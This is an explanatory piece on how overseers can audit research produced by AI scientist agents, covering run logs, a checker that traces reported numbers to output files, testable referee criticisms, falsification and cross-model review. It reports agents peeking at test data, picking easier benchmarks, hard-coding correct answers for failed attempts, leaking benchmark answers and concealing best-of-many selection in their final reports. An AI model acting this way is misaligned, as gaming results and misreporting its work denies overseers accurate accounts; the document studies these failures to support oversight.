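A log of every analysis shows reviewers what a finished report leaves out. In the persona experiment, reviewers passed most analyses without knowing that each agent had fitted 99 others. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk on AI systems that do research, describes similar problems in machine learning, where the systems looked at test data during training and chose easier benchmarks over representative ones. A record of the files the systems opened and the tests they ran could expose both problems.

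The workflow of Hans and Bilionis uses a recorder to save the command, any error messages and a digital fingerprint of each output file for every substantial run. Failed runs stay in the record. For one paper, Codex made 71 recorded runs in its first attempt and later replaced 11 of them, while its other two attempts took 12 runs each and replaced none. All three attempts ended with every claim marked as matched, so the final status alone would not have shown this difference.

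The harness should keep this log, because an agent's own account of its work can be incomplete. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' final reports mentioned this selection briefly or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew about it.

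The logs matter even if an agent rarely cheats. If it cheats in 1% of its runs, an audit of 138 papers with one run per paper would include one or two runs with cheating. The overseer would need the logs to find out which papers were affected.

### Tracing a number to its source

The simplest way to check an agent's numbers is to search its output files for each one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this catches very little. They examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers in *Into the Unknown*. Of these, 211 were actual results, and human labelers found no proper support for 53 of those results.

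Only six of the 53 unsupported numbers were missing from the agents' files. The other 47 were there but described something else. For example, one agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported a single run's result as the average of three. One paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. A plain search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

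In an audit, this kind of mistake could become a false accusation. An agent might compare a published average with the wrong row of its own output and report a discrepancy, citing a number that does appear in its files.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around each number. Let C be the set of words near the number in the paper, and E the set of words that label a value in an output file. The score is

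|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in the two sets together, and |C| is the number of words in C. If C has eight words, E has four and they share three, the score is 3 / (√9 × √8), or about 0.35. A number needs a score of at least 0.12.

The number must also score higher than ten decoys, which the checker makes by raising or lowering the number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place, so that 0.4583 becomes 0.4585, 0.4581 and so on. If a decoy fits the surrounding words as well as the real number does, the match could be a coincidence.

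The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the human labelers agreed with 78 of those (92%). But the labelers found support for 80 of the 126 results it left uncertified. An overseer who treated all uncertified results as false would therefore be wrong about most of them.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the labelers, made the opposite kind of mistake. It recognized 95% of the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. On a subset that Alfaqeeh and colleagues hadn't used to tune any method, 52 numbers passed both the model and the checker, and 51 of those were supported. An overseer could accept numbers that pass both and have a person review the rest.

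A traceable number can still come from a bad analysis. If an agent drops the wrong respondents, for example, its estimate will be wrong but will still match the output file.

### Turning criticisms into tests

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors, describes the largest experiment with agents reviewing one another. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Most studies involved training or examining small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

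*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that referees who read only the text could hardly tell flawed drafts from corrected ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected drafts disclosed the weakness, and the referees treated that disclosure as a new fault.

An agent editor did better by reading the code. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each of three submissions, including a script that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor warned the others, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

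A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data.

| Referee's rating | Criticisms tested | Overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

About half of the criticisms that referees rated as major did not overturn the conclusion. Of the 101 criticisms that did overturn one, referees had rated 24 as minor, so an auditor who tested only the major criticisms would have missed those 24. The test scripts could also contain mistakes, which is a good reason to publish each test with the criticism it checks.

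Someone also has to interpret the test results. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. In an audit, the same mistake would mean declaring a finding false when the analysis was inconclusive. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise describes the agents' research as rigorous but still in need of human guidance.

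### Trying to break the claim

Fa and Culjak propose that agents first try to falsify a claim. A result would be incomplete without the best attempt to refute it. Journals would require a runnable analysis package so that reviewers could have an agent attack the main conclusion. Researchers used to skip many such tests because each took time, but agents can run them quickly.

Fa and Culjak used US health survey data from 2017 and 2018 to illustrate the problem. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and another to find no relationship. Both agents succeeded, using methods researchers could defend.

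The first agent estimated that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per liter, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.068 to −0.023. The second reported its result per nanomole, which converts to 0.005 points higher per 10 nanomoles, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060.

These results are more compatible than they seem. The second agent's analysis can't rule out the first agent's estimate of −0.045, which lies inside the second agent's interval. That interval is about 2.4 times as wide as the first. An agent told to break a finding could therefore appear to succeed by choosing a less precise analysis. An auditor who claims a refutation should show that the new estimate excludes the published effect, or at least any effect large enough to matter.

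Agents can already carry out some of this work. POPPER, a 2025 system that Fa and Culjak cite, runs a series of falsification tests and combines their results while controlling the false-positive rate. It validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians, in a fraction of the time. But it uses only existing databases, and Fa and Culjak stress that more analysis of the same data can't replace an experiment designed to tell competing explanations apart.

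Searching for failure also introduces bias. In an experiment described earlier, a model told to be brutally critical reached the wrong conclusion about a real effect in nearly every report. An overseer should therefore apply the same checks to a refutation as to the original claim.

### A second opinion from another model family

About two-thirds of the agents in *A Society of AI Scientists* ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model family shared blind spots. Making one of them a reviewer doesn't remove those blind spots. Torres summarizes an account by Yue Shen, whose team used a separate reviewer agent in a protein-design competition. The reviewer helped, but it couldn't guarantee correct work because it shared the other agents' assumptions.

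Some systems now deliberately mix model families. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents, draws its review panels from different families where possible. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a reviewer from another family reruns each study from its records before the original agent revises the paper.

Reviewers from different model families can disagree considerably. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers that GPT-6 Astra had already judged. Opus passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, and Astra had passed six. They agreed on 22, but two judges with those pass rates would agree on about 17 by chance.

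The OpenAI and Anthropic judges both ranked OpenAI's agents cleanest, so favoritism probably doesn't explain that ranking. But doubling the pass rate would greatly change how the public saw the results. The judges' models may not be the only reason their results differed, since they also used different harnesses and had different access to files. When two reviewers disagree about a flag, an overseer learns only that someone needs to check it.

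### Sampling the flags and asking the authors

An overseer can estimate how many of an audit's flags are false by having specialists check a random sample. Suppose an audit raises 2,035 flags, as the one on Saez and Zucman did, and specialists reject 10 of the 100 they check. The 95% confidence interval for the share of false flags would run from about 5% to 18%. At half an hour per flag, checking the sample would take 50 hours, compared with about 1,000 for the full list.

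Someone other than the auditor should draw the sample, and the most serious flags should all be checked because errors in them do the most damage. The agent rated 147 of its flags as serious, so checking them all would take about 74 hours.

Each sampled flag should also have two checkers. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, one labeler judged 20 numbers a second time without seeing the first answers, and only 75% of the new labels matched the old ones. Two labelers working from written rules agreed on 45 of 48 numbers, after one of them corrected four labels that broke the rules.

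Checking the agent's flags won't find errors it missed, and the low detection rates in Brodeur's trial suggest that a quick human search won't find most of them either. The overseer can estimate how many errors the agent misses by planting known errors in copies of a few papers and giving it those copies along with the other papers.

Authors can often settle a flag faster than anyone else, because they know which version of a file they deposited or why they dropped certain respondents. After the ICML contest, authors confirmed several of the reported errors and began correcting them. There is little evidence on how many false flags a reply would remove before publication. Authors also have a reason to defend their work, so an auditor should ask for evidence, such as the missing file or a corrected script, and rerun the analysis with it.

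The auditor can limit the burden on authors by sending only the flags that survived a runnable test or a human check, with the most serious first. A fixed deadline for replies prevents authors from blocking publication by staying silent. If they dispute a flag that the auditor still believes is right, the auditor can publish the flag and the authors' reply together.
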